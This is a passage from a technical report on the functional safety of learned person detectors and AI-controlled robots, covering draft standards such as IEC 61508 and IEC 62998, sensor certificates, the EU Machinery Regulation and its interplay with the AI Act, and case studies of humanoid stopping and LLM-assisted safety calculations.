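Steimers and Bömer criticised the classification while the report was still a draft. They object that the usage levels do not reflect the actual risk from the whole system and its application. They also object that the technology class depends only on whether current or future standards cover a technology, even though the report was written because current standards do not cover AI. In their view, the technology's own features play no part in the classification.

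The published grid still has the first problem. It puts a detector that stops a very weak robot, for which PL b is enough, and a detector that stops an arm capable of killing someone both at A1. Designers account for the severity of the hazard separately, when they determine the required PL or SIL. But a manufacturer also needs to know whether additional methods that are good enough for PL b are good enough for PL d, and the grid doesn't distinguish between the two.

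Because the classification depends on standards, a detector could move from class III to class II when ISO and IEC publish new methods, even if its weights are unchanged and it still misses the same objects. This makes sense if assessors use the class only to see whether a recognised method exists, but a buyer who takes "class II" to mean that the network is safer than one in class III would be misled.

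KAN's article recommends the draft's chapter on the properties of AI as a better basis for judging risk. The published report includes a note that the factors in that chapter are highly relevant to the classification. It also distinguishes models that engineers can analyse from those, such as most neural networks, that are too complex to understand and verify. The technology's features therefore now play some part in the classification, but the definitions of the classes still refer to existing standards.

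### What the third edition of IEC 61508 changes

The classes are moving from guidance into the standard. In 2025 IEC circulated drafts of the third edition for a vote. Under the draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation.

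The draft of Part 1 mentions Class III only in a note, which allows SILs for the hardware that runs such software. A computer could therefore have a SIL 2 rating while the standard provided no way to assess the network running on it. Treating the two separately is consistent with the difference between hardware failures and missed detections, but a buyer could easily mistake the computer's rating for a rating of the whole detector.

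IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, on software, has a different scope. It covers both class II and class III, and mentions TR 5469 and TS 22440 only in a note. TR 5469 defines class III as the class for which no adequate methods are known. A class III network would therefore presumably fail to meet the standard, so including the class might have much the same result as excluding it. A manufacturer could also read the inclusion as permission to follow the ordinary software requirements and claim a SIL.

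The mismatch may be an editing error. The two drafts cite different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes, and IEC's draft of Part 4 uses one of the numbers cited in Part 1 for an unrelated term, the direct verification of software tools. The public summary of the final draft, in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, lists a clarification of AI by software technology class among the changes but leaves the treatment of class III unclear.

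Voting on the final draft of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. The public listing still shows the standard as in development, with no result or publication date. *Standards Development*, a page by the 61508 Association, an industry group that contributes to the revision, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. That estimate may be old, because the page also places the earlier committee vote in 2026, when it took place in 2025. The 2010 edition remains the published standard until the third edition appears.

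The new edition adds few rules for AI. In IEC's draft of Part 3, the only ones are references to outside guidance, which appear in the scope section. The draft has an annex on "data driven systems", but its headings concern software that users configure with data, such as adjustable parameters, rather than software trained on examples.

### How much depends on TS 22440

A working group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists is writing TS 22440, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German notice of Part 1, describes that part as a companion to the applicable functional safety standards. Part 1 covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469.

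| Document | Contents | Latest listed stage |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-1, third edition | General requirements | Voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026 |
| IEC 61508-3, third edition | Software requirements | Final text registered for approval on 1 June 2026 |
| TS 22440-1 | Requirements for AI | In development |
| TS 22440-2 | Guidance | In development |
| TS 22440-3 | Examples | Comments on the committee draft closed in April 2026 |

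The dates for the software part and the examples come from IEC's listing and from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Flehmig and colleagues describe the whole specification as a committee draft, a stage at which experts still comment on the content. If IEC publishes the third edition first and keeps the rule for class II, a manufacturer with a class II detector will have to wait for the additional requirements before claiming conformity.

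IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it lets a manufacturer claim the target failure rate for a safety function after meeting every requirement in the standard. Those requirements could therefore determine what a SIL means for a neural network.

Such a claim would be much harder to defend for a person detector than for conventional software. If TS 22440 required only careful data collection, training and documentation, the detector in the example cell might qualify for SIL 2 despite missing one person in 1,000. If it required a measured miss rate for the expected number of entries, the manufacturer would have to run the very large test described earlier, restrict access or keep a conventional sensor.

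Companies that sell safety equipment help lead this work. In slides for a talk, Lundteigen (2024) listed working group chairs, called convenors, from Siemens and NVIDIA for IEC 61508 and from NVIDIA for TR 5469. Consultants had held these roles before. A convenor cannot settle the text alone, since national committees vote on the drafts. Large companies also bring engineers and test data that consultants may lack. But both companies have a commercial interest in requirements that their customers can meet.

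### A standard for sensors that detect people

IEC 62998 deals more directly with detection. IEC published its first part as a technical specification in 2019 and is now turning it into a full standard. Voting on a draft closed on 1 May 2026, and the European listing gives September 2027 as the publication date.

The draft of IEC 62998-1 is meant to fill a gap between two kinds of standard. IEC 61496, the product standard for light curtains and laser scanners, gives clear rules for particular technologies, but mainly for indoor use and for detecting parts of adult bodies, which it represents by shape and reflectivity. IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1 allow any technology but give too little guidance on whether a sensor will detect a person in rain, dust or bright light. The draft covers sensors that detect people, and it explicitly includes classifying people or distinguishing them from other objects.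 The detector in the example cell has to distinguish workers from carts.

Under the draft, a manufacturer states what the sensor can detect and under which conditions. A loss of detection capability occurs when the sensor fails to detect something within those limits. This definition describes a missed detection much better than component failure does. For example, if the manufacturer states that the sensor detects people in any posture, failing to detect someone bending over a box counts as a loss of detection capability, even if every part of the sensor works.

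The draft links its performance classes to PL and SIL. One table sets limits on the loss of detection capability from environmental interference, and an annex lists the demand rates behind such limits, which a hardware failure rate does not take into account. Another table sets minimum probabilities that a sensor's decision is correct. A third caps the performance class that a designer can claim for two sensors combined.

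The draft also covers people whom machinery standards often leave out. An annex lists body measurements for children, and according to a note, sensors in public places may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands.

The draft would be most useful for specifying what a neural detector must detect and how dependably. It is less useful for judging whether the developers trained the network well, because it has no chapter on training data. Its limits for environmental interference would not directly cover a posture that misleads the detector in good light. The 2019 specification is available now, but a manufacturer cannot yet cite the draft revision as a published requirement.

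### Borrowing from road vehicles

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles as a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document it issues to meet an urgent need without the full process for an international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 on malfunctions and ISO 21448 on performance insufficiencies to systems that contain AI. It describes how to derive safety requirements for the AI, manage the data, monitor the system after release and assemble the evidence into a safety argument.

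A factory developer can reuse much of ISO/PAS 8800. Checking whether training images include people in unusual clothing takes similar work for a road vehicle and a factory machine, as does recording which version of a network produced a test result. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson reused the standard for their machine gate.

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the developer has already analysed the vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and knows what the AI has to achieve. A factory developer who borrows its methods can replace ISO 26262 with ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1, but neither provides ISO 21448's systematic search for situations in which a system without faults gives a wrong result. If the developer adopts only the data requirements from ISO/PAS 8800, that search may never happen.

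The risk scales also differ. ISO 26262 assigns a car function an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) based on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver or others can still prevent the harm. There is no general conversion from an ASIL to a performance level (PL), and a factory cell without an operator has nobody in the driver's role. The developer still has to derive an acceptable miss rate from the factory's own hazards. This step is easy to get wrong, as in the machine gate project, where the target fell short of the assigned PL.

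Carmakers also have far more shared evidence to draw on than companies that install robot cells. A carmaker sells thousands of cars with the same cameras in the same positions and can collect difficult cases from all of them, while an installer may build only one cell of each layout. Following ISO/PAS 8800 can improve a factory detector's development, but it does not show that the protective stop meets ISO 13849-1 or IEC 61508.

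## Who certifies what, and what the law will require

Whichever standard a manufacturer follows, a buyer usually sees only a SIL or PL on a data sheet next to the word "certified". The certificate may cover a chip, a sensor, a design on paper, a complete machine or a cell on a factory floor. Most of these certificates do not establish that a robot arm will stop for a person. European law will soon require an outside body to assess some learned safety functions, but there is disagreement about which ones.

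### From a chip to an installed cell

| What the claim covers | Example | Who signs | What a buyer may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip "capable" of a SIL | Safety island of NVIDIA's IGX Thor | The maker, or a certification body if there is a certificate | Designers may use the part in functions up to that level |
| Certified sensor | Sonair's ultrasonic sensor | A certification body | This version performs the stated function, with the stated failure rate |
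| Inspected concept | NVIDIA's trailer loading | An inspection body | Outsiders have reviewed the design, but not an installation |
| Assessed machine | A complete robot | The manufacturer, after an outside assessment where the law requires one | The machine conforms for its stated use |
| Installed cell | A robot, cameras and conveyor working together | The integrator, or a factory that builds its own cell | Somebody has assessed this layout and this work |

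Designers may use a "SIL 2 capable" product in safety functions up to SIL 2. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for Sonair's sensor states that the manufacturer's design process met the requirements for SIL 2 and that the sensor must not be used in a safety function with a higher level. The function may still reach only a lower level, because its level also depends on its other parts. Likewise, "SIL 3 capable" applies to NVIDIA's safety island, not to a network running elsewhere on the chip. According to Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026), TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the whole computer and its software in June for "certification readiness".

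The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes one party, the manufacturer, responsible for a machine or cell, even if an outside body has examined it. The manufacturer must sign a declaration of conformity. A company that joins several machines into one working unit counts as a manufacturer, and so does a factory that builds a cell for its own use.

### Sonair's ultrasonic sensor

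exida dated its certificate for Sonair's sensor, the ADAR One, 29 June 2026. It covers one hardware version and one software version. It defines the safety function as detecting people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone, and then bringing the machine to a safe state or keeping it there.

This function does not require the sensor to tell a person from a cart. According to *Sonair to Debut 3D Ultrasonic Sensor for Autonomous Robots*, the sensor uses beamforming, as sonar and medical ultrasound do. Beamforming combines the signals from many small transducers with slightly different delays, so that echoes from one direction reinforce each other. Engineers can calculate the delays from the transducers' positions, without training a model. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, described the safety channel to Machine Design as deterministic. Everything he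 and exida describe is measurement, so the safety function appears not to use learning, though neither states outright that the sensor's software contains no trained model.

Sandven also told The Robot Report that a humanoid robot has to distinguish people from objects, and that a certified safety sensor is an obvious part of doing so reliably (Wessling, 2026, *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified*). The certified function covers only the first step, detecting that something is there.

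The certificate lists failure rates for the hardware. In a billion hours, the sensor would have 2,951 dangerous failures, and its own checks would detect 2,801 of them, a diagnostic coverage of 95%. The 150 undetected failures give a PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one every 760 years. That is 15% of the PL d limit for an entire protective stop, so exida requires the designer to add up the failure rates of every product in the function. Seven of these sensors in one function would exceed the limit even if the controller and brakes never failed.

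Integrators who use Sonair's certified ADAR One sensor still have to calculate the PFH of the whole stop, set the separation distance and check that nothing blocks the sensor's view. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* says they can add the sensor without writing a custom safety case for each deployment, because the certification "does that work upfront", but the certification covers only the sensor.

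The failure rates also don't establish whether a person reflects enough sound for the sensor to detect them. IEC 61496 assumes optical sensors and specifies test pieces by diameter, but an ultrasonic sensor's response depends on how strongly an object reflects sound and how large a target it presents. Sandven told Wessling that the detection tests therefore had to be expressed in acoustic terms, and that Sonair used IEC 62998 for this because it does not assume any particular technology. The documentation ran to many thousands of pages. Sonair had expected to finish by the end of 2025 but took about six months longer.

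The maker of a neural detector could take the same route through IEC 62998 but would find it harder to define the tests. Engineers can measure how well a jacket reflects sound, but they have no comparable measure of how easily a network will recognise the person wearing it.

### Agility's Digit

Digit, a humanoid robot made by the US company Agility Robotics, moves goods in warehouses and factories. It has several safety credentials, but none covers detecting people. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists a safety controller that meets PL d, an emergency stop button, and a stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot has slowed down. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit passed a safety field inspection at an online retail customer's site. The inspector was a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL), a private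 laboratory recognised by the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, though that recognition does not extend to the robot.

*Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, a market research page from New Market Pitch, dates the inspection to November 2025. It also reports that every Digit in use works in a cage or a segregated zone because the robot cannot yet detect people. If so, the inspection gives a buyer some assurance about a robot kept apart from people at that site, but no reason to let people approach it.

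Agility is developing a human detection system so that people can work close to its robot, Digit. According to OODA Loop's *Agility robotics sharpens safety focus*, chief executive Peggy Johnson said in November 2025 that a first prototype was in the company's labs and that Agility was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027. In June 2026, Agility announced that the system would use NVIDIA's IGX Thor and its safety software. Robotics 24/7 reported that the two companies planned to have NVIDIA's inspection lab check Digit's software and AI components against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and TR 5469 before "final third-party certification". The announcement gave no date for that certification.

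Neither product is a neural person detector with a full certificate. A buyer who is offered one should check which people and postures the certificate covers, in what light and at what distance, and whether it gives a miss rate for a stated number of entries per hour. The certificate should also identify the version of the network.

### An inspection lab run by the supplier

NVIDIA's inspection lab checks whether companies such as Agility have integrated its platform correctly. ANAB, ANSI's accreditation board, has accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. More than 43 companies have joined, most of them in robotics.

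A robot maker first asks NVIDIA's lab to inspect its product. NVIDIA's experts compare the product with requirements for functional safety, AI safety and cybersecurity, taking NVIDIA's own hardware and software as already assessed. They then issue a report and an Inspection Certificate, which give NVIDIA's opinion but do not make the robot certified. The robot maker takes both to an independent certification body, such as TÜV Rheinland, exida or UL Solutions, which decides whether to issue the final certificate.

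NVIDIA profits when customers bring robots with its computers to market, so it has a financial interest in the results of its own inspections. Its inspectors may also share the assumptions of the colleagues who designed the platform. If those designers overlooked a way the camera monitor can fail, an inspector who checks that the customer has connected the monitor as intended will probably overlook it too.

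The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 allows inspection bodies inside companies that design or supply what they inspect, as long as different people do the two jobs. The head of ANSI says in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Physical AI Full stack safety* that the accreditation confirms the lab's "competence and impartiality". NVIDIA's engineers also know the platform better than an outside assessor could after a few weeks with the documents, and are well placed to notice when a customer has misconfigured it.

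The main reply to the conflict of interest is that an independent body makes the final decision, but the protection this gives depends on how much that body checks for itself. NVIDIA promotes the lab as a way to save time and cost, because partners "don't need to reevaluate the platform from scratch". Skipping re-evaluation is reasonable for the hardware and operating software, which TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland have assessed in part. It would be much less reasonable for person detection, because the miss rate depends on the customer's cameras, layout and workforce, which no platform assessment could have covered. A buyer can ask the certification body which tests it ran or witnessed and which results it took from NVIDIA's report.

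### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational safety in Europe. The regulation as first published in 2023 gave the date as 14 January.

The Regulation sets essential health and safety requirements in broad terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, the standard becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a product built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers of most machines assess conformity themselves, but for products in Annex I they may need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess conformity.

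A notified body must always assess the products listed in Part A of Annex I. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such a system built in. For these machines, the notified body examines only that system. If a robot maker buys a component that a notified body has already assessed, the maker does not need another outside assessment merely for installing it.

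Part B includes protective devices designed to detect people. Manufacturers may assess these devices without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. That option is of little use for learned detectors at present because, according to EUROGIP, no harmonised standards on AI are available under the Regulation. The European Commission's draft minutes of an April meeting, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), record that experts had nearly finished reviewing about 670 existing standards. The Commission will restrict the listing of any standard that does not cover a new requirement, such as those on AI.

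One requirement of the Regulation is that errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. No neural detector could meet this requirement if it were read literally, since all of them eventually miss someone. But where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. It doesn't specify an acceptable miss rate, so the manufacturer and the notified body have to decide how close is sufficient.

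For self-evolving systems, the Regulation adds that the machine must not act outside its defined task and space, and that people must be able to correct it at all times. The system must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data remain available for a year. After an accident in the example cell, a record of the network's outputs would show only that it had reported an empty cell, so investigators would also need the images to find out why.

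exida issued Sonair's certificate under the old Directive. Such certificates stay valid until they expire, but according to the minutes, the product must also meet any new requirements that apply to it. A manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only AI, only cybersecurity or both. Sonair would presumably need to deal only with cybersecurity.

Participants at the same meeting discussed a conflict that could affect every unfenced cell. France argued that the Regulation requires physical guards against moving parts, while the draft revision of ISO 12100 would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. Some objected that physical guards should not be the only lawful solution. The group broadly agreed that the draft needed to be improved and brought into line with the Regulation.

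### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A model that keeps learning in service clearly has it. Most safety developers freeze the model after training, so that its internal numbers no longer change. It is disputed whether a frozen model has self-evolving behaviour.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term covers frozen networks. On its reading, the term refers to what a system can do because it has learned, whenever that learning took place. A frozen network still responds to situations nobody programmed, and its behaviour is hard to predict. Intertek includes pre-trained classifiers and systems whose reinforcement learning has ended. It refers to "expert interpretations" without naming any. It also sells assessments of machinery and AI, so the wide reading would bring it business.

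The Regulation's explanation gives this reading some support. The legislators put self-evolving systems in Annex I because of characteristics "such as data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen network has the first two. They also exempted software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector can no longer learn, but engineers trained it to recognise people rather than programming explicit rules for doing so.

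The wording also supports a narrower reading. If every trained model counted as self-evolving, the legislators could have written only "using machine learning". The Regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests change after the sale. It also refers to the machine's own learning phase, during which neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a dangerous way.

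The wide reading seems to fit the purpose of the rule better. If developers follow TR 5469 and end training during development, a category limited to models that learn in service would cover almost no safety functions. The detector that overlooks a worker bending over a box would also be exempt from mandatory assessment, although it is opaque and depends on data, the two properties that worried the legislators. But the narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", and a court might prefer it.

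The practical effect depends on how the detector reaches the market:

| Frozen person detector | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a protective device | Notified body always | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover every requirement |
| Built into a robot by the robot's maker | Notified body examines the detector | The maker may assess it alone, unless Annex I lists the machine for another reason |

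The dispute makes little difference for a detector sold separately until harmonised standards on AI exist. It matters much more for the cases in the second row, which include the example cell if the company that builds it also trains the network. On the narrow reading, that company could declare the cell's stop in conformity without outside examination, even if the stop missed one entry in 1,000. The declaration might well be wrong, and the authorities could act against the product, but perhaps only after an accident.

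Official guidance has not settled the question. A group of experts, with a subgroup on functional safety and AI, is writing a guide to the Regulation for the European Commission. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. They cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The drafters had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The finished guide will not be binding, so a manufacturer who wants to avoid the risk can follow the wide reading and involve a notified body from the start.

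### How machinery left the AI Act's direct duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 would have added a second set of duties for many of the same products. It treats certain AI safety components as high-risk and regulates their risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, changed this for machinery and took effect on 27 July 2026. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, legislators proposed the change at short notice and disputed it for a long time.

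The amendment moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The high-risk duties do not apply directly to products under Section B. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until harmonised standards on AI exist for machinery, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

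EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the whole machine. It says the aim is to reorganise the duties, not abolish them, and that the result depends on what the Commission writes. For a person detector, the rules on training data may matter most, because the Machinery Regulation's present section on control systems contains no such rules. For more than 18 months after January 2027, a notified body will therefore have to judge a learned detector by general requirements that do not cover how its developers chose the training images.

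The delegated acts may not end the dispute about frozen models, because they will add requirements without changing the list of products that need a notified body. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, one condition for treating a product's AI as high-risk was that the product needed third-party assessment. If that condition carries over, the meaning of "self-evolving" could determine whether a built-in detector has to meet the new requirements. In May 2026 the Commission consulted on *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), but these set out a general method for all sectors and predate the change for machinery.

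The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and systems meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance are excluded. A network that only slows the arm to avoid needless stops would probably not qualify. A network that mutes a forklift's sensors can hardly be meant for performance alone, even if a supplier might argue that the aim is faster loading, because it is there to make sure that nobody is in the trailer.

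### The United States

OSHA regulates employers and does not approve machines before sale. Sandven told Machine Design that North American machine safety builds on the same international standards, so an integrator and its assessor can use a certificate such as exida's as evidence. The integrator and the local authority give final approval of an installation.

Field inspections such as Digit's fit this approach. An inspector examines the robot where it works, with its actual floor layout and barriers. This helps in assessing learned detectors, because their miss rate depends on the site. But a few days on site is too short to measure how often rare misses occur.

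## What follows for AI agents that act in the physical world

In the cells described so far, a trained network finds people while an ordinary program decides how the robot moves. In newer robots, a trained model also makes that decision. A robot foundation model, trained on data from many tasks and often many kinds of robot, takes in camera images and usually a written or spoken instruction, and produces movement commands. An operator can ask the robot to put the blue bottle on the bench without anyone having to program the movement. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assesses 324 published models that can handle objects. Nobody can list every movement an agent controlled by such a model will make, so an assessor cannot compare its behaviour with a complete specification.

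### Limits that hold whatever the agent does

The functional safety standards accommodate such an agent by keeping it out of the safety function. The agent proposes movements, and a separate function with its own sensors limits the robot's speed and force and where it may move. This arrangement is one of the three uses of AI that TR 5469 covers. Kube and colleagues likewise want the safety checks to be a separate component that developers can test independently of the model.

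Suppose an agent takes over the arm in the example cell, and a certified laser scanner, instead of the neural detector, triggers the protective stop. The agent examines ten camera images a second and sends new target positions to the motors. A safety controller on another computer reads the arm's position and speed from its own sensors. It cuts the power if the tip moves faster than 1.0 metre per second or leaves the area the installer drew, or if the scanner detects anything within the protective separation distance.

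That distance stays at 1.21 metres whatever the agent does, because the formula assumes that the arm heads straight for the person at the highest speed the controller allows. The designer only needs to add a small margin for the speed the arm can gain before the controller reacts. An assessor can therefore rate the stop without knowing anything about the model. Instructing the model never to exceed 1.0 metre per second would not achieve the same thing, because the network that might get a movement wrong would also be applying the rule.

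The agent can still change some quantities in the calculation by picking things up. A heavy load lengthens the braking distance. A half-metre rod in the gripper brings the moving tip half a metre closer to the person, so the arm needs 1.71 metres of separation. A knife can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a padded gripper. Engineers normally know which parts a robot will carry, but an agent told to tidy a bench may pick up anything on it. The designer has to base the calculation on the most hazardous object the arm could lift, or keep hazardous objects out of its reach.

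### Harm made of permitted movements

Limits on speed, force and area address collisions, but they don't prevent harm from a slow, gentle movement with the wrong object. For example, an agent could hand a worker acid instead of the cleaning solution they asked for without exceeding any of these limits.

| What the robot does | Whether limits on speed, force and area prevent the harm |
|---|---|
| Swings its arm at somebody walking past | Yes |
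| Presses somebody against a shelf | Yes, if the force limit suits the body part and the tool |
| Leaves a pallet in front of an emergency exit | Only if the installer has excluded that area |
| Hands over acid instead of cleaning solution | No |
| Stacks boxes so badly that they fall an hour later | No |
| Pours together two products that form a toxic gas | No |

In the last case, each movement might be acceptable by itself. The robot may fetch either bottle and pour from either, but a function that checks one movement at a time keeps no record of what is already in the bucket.

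Standards for humanoid robots do little to fill this gap so far. ISO is drafting safety requirements for industrial robots that have to balance (ISO 25785-1), but the scope excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as acids and molten metals. China has published six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Their accuracy requirements include a success rate of at least 90% for picking up a rigid object with one arm, and 85% for soft or easily damaged objects, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an article in the Beijing Daily (北京日报). One of the drafters calls such figures a minimum, and they may help buyers compare products, but a robot that fails one grasp in ten is far too unreliable to keep acid away from people.

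A better approach is to define the harm so that a simple device can check for it. A barcode reader at a handover hatch could keep the hatch locked unless the bottle's code matches the order. Suppose the agent makes 20 deliveries an hour and picks the wrong bottle once in 10,000, which is one error every 500 hours. If the reader lets one wrong bottle in 1,000 through, a worker receives one every 500,000 hours. That rate, 2 per million hours, is still twice the limit for PL d but 1,000 times lower than the agent's alone. The calculation holds only if the agent's errors and the reader's are independent. A mislabeled bottle would get past the reader, and past the agent too if it relies on labels.

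### A language model that helps write the checks

Someone has to translate safety rules into checks that a computer can run. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, give part of this work to a language model. During design, they instruct the model to act as a senior functional safety expert and have it extract quantities such as maximum speed and signal delay from ISO 13849-1. A program combines these into a condition that must hold while the robot works:

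d ≥ v × T + 1.5 × b

Here d is the distance between person and robot, v their maximum relative speed, T the delay from the camera to the stop signal, and b the robot's braking distance. While the robot is running, an ordinary program evaluates the condition, so the same measurements always give the same result. The language model is not used at this stage.

The condition leaves out most of the person's movement. T ends when the system sends the stop signal, but the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. The only allowance for this is the extra half of the braking distance. If the robot slows at a constant rate, that covers a person moving at up to a quarter of the robot's speed before braking.

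In the example cell, with the longest delay Huang and colleagues measured (0.058 seconds), the condition permits a gap of 0.38 metres, but the person and arm would together cover 0.78 metres before the arm stopped. The full sum from ISO/TS 15066 gives 1.10 metres. Part of the problem may be the source, because ISO 13849-1 grades control systems and the rules for distances are in ISO 13855 and the robot standards. Huang and colleagues say that engineers must verify the model's output, but a reviewer could miss this error because each term in the formula is plausible.

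The hardware is the stronger part of the project. Two identical computer boards process images independently, each with its own power supply and watchdog. They exchange heartbeat signals, and each measures the other's voltage. A board orders an emergency stop if its image processing takes too long. Over 10,000 processing cycles, the average delay was 35 to 40 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues call the longest delay, 58 milliseconds, the worst case, but 10,000 cycles at that speed take only about six minutes. The longest times for the three processing steps in the same test add up to 76 milliseconds, so a longer delay is possible.

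In fault-injection tests, the system detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds, a drop in supply voltage in 38 and a lost heartbeat in 52. A sensor fault on one board took two seconds to detect, because the designers set a long threshold so that the system would not react to brief disturbances. A person can walk 3.2 metres in that time, so protection depends on the other board still receiving usable sensor data. After a serious fault, a board needs about 40 seconds to restart, and the other runs alone in the meantime. This two-board arrangement fits the single-fault rule of category 3.

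None of these results show how often the system fails to detect a person. One test scene included a partly hidden worker, but the published results for that scene are processing times. If both boards run the same network, as the symmetrical design suggests, they will tend to miss the same people. Huang and colleagues do not claim certification. They describe their work as a practical path towards category 3 and PL d, though the evidence supports the category much better than the performance level.

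Besides measuring distance, they trained software to recognise objects that do not belong in the workspace and dangerous behaviour, such as a fall. This kind of check might catch the wrong bottle. For unusual objects, the AUROC was 84%, 75% and 45% on three sets of industrial data (50% is chance). For behaviour, it averaged 75%. Both programs ran on a workstation because they were too demanding for the boards. Where the hazard allows it, a barcode reader is a far more dependable check.

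### When cutting the power causes the accident

An industrial arm that loses power can hold its position with brakes, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens called this difference the fail-passive gap and built a cell to find exactly where the usual methods stop working.

A Unitree G1, a humanoid sold for research and education, carries a small cube between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. Conveyors close off most of the edge, and a light curtain guards the open side. When someone interrupts the curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop command over a wireless link with its own error checks. A program on the robot receives the command and uses the balancing software to bring the robot to a standstill. The robot remains standing, under power, until someone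 confirms the restart. The G1's walking software is proprietary, and the safety controller directs the task, so no foundation model is involved. A humanoid with one would face the same problem of stopping without falling.

The table gives the time each stage takes and whether established methods can rate its dependability.

| Stage | Time | Established methods apply |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Yes |
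| Input module | 4–10 ms | Yes |
| Safety controller | 15–40 ms | Yes |
| Wireless link | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before it times out | Yes |
| Program on the robot receives the command | 5–20 ms | No |
| Robot comes to a stable stand | 300–1,000 ms | No |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, including 39 milliseconds for the wireless link. If the link instead takes 192 milliseconds, the timeout they treat as the upper bound, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walks 1.8 to 2.0 metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the workspace. The curtain's intrusion distance and any steps the robot takes towards the person must be added. They publish no separation distance for the cell, but one calculated this way would require placing the curtain well back from the robot or confining the robot to a small part of its workspace.

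The robot's own stop accounts for most of the delay and nearly all of the uncertainty. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot must put that foot down somewhere suitable before it can stand still. Stopping too abruptly can make it fall. Once it is standing, it remains safe only while its software, sensors and motors keep working, which is not true of a fence or a braked arm.

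The right category for this stop is uncertain. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to stop category 1, in which the machine stops under control and then loses power. But the G1 keeps its power to stay upright, which fits category 2 better.

The reported tests interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand in all twelve trials, after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. By the zero-failure calculation, twelve successes rule out only failure rates above about 22%. The trials show that the mechanism works but provide very little evidence of how often it would fail. Tests of reliability and stopping distance are still to come.

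Ding and colleagues claim only that everything up to the wireless link can use certified components and the usual calculations, as in the Siemens emergency stop described earlier. They have yet to do the calculation for the installed parts. The receiving program and the balancing software have no failure rate or diagnostic coverage figures, so the complete function has no performance level. The two programs share a computer with no safety rating, and a crash could disable both. The robot has its own lidar-based stop for obstacles, but they leave it out of the safety argument because nobody has established that it is independent.

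Ding and colleagues mention limiting the robot's speed and using physical measures against falls, which could reduce the problem. They also describe a trained monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes while a safe stop is still possible, though this gives a probability, not a guarantee. According to 北京日报, the Chinese standards suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed, a robot could still travel up to about 0.6 metres in Ding and colleagues' worst case.

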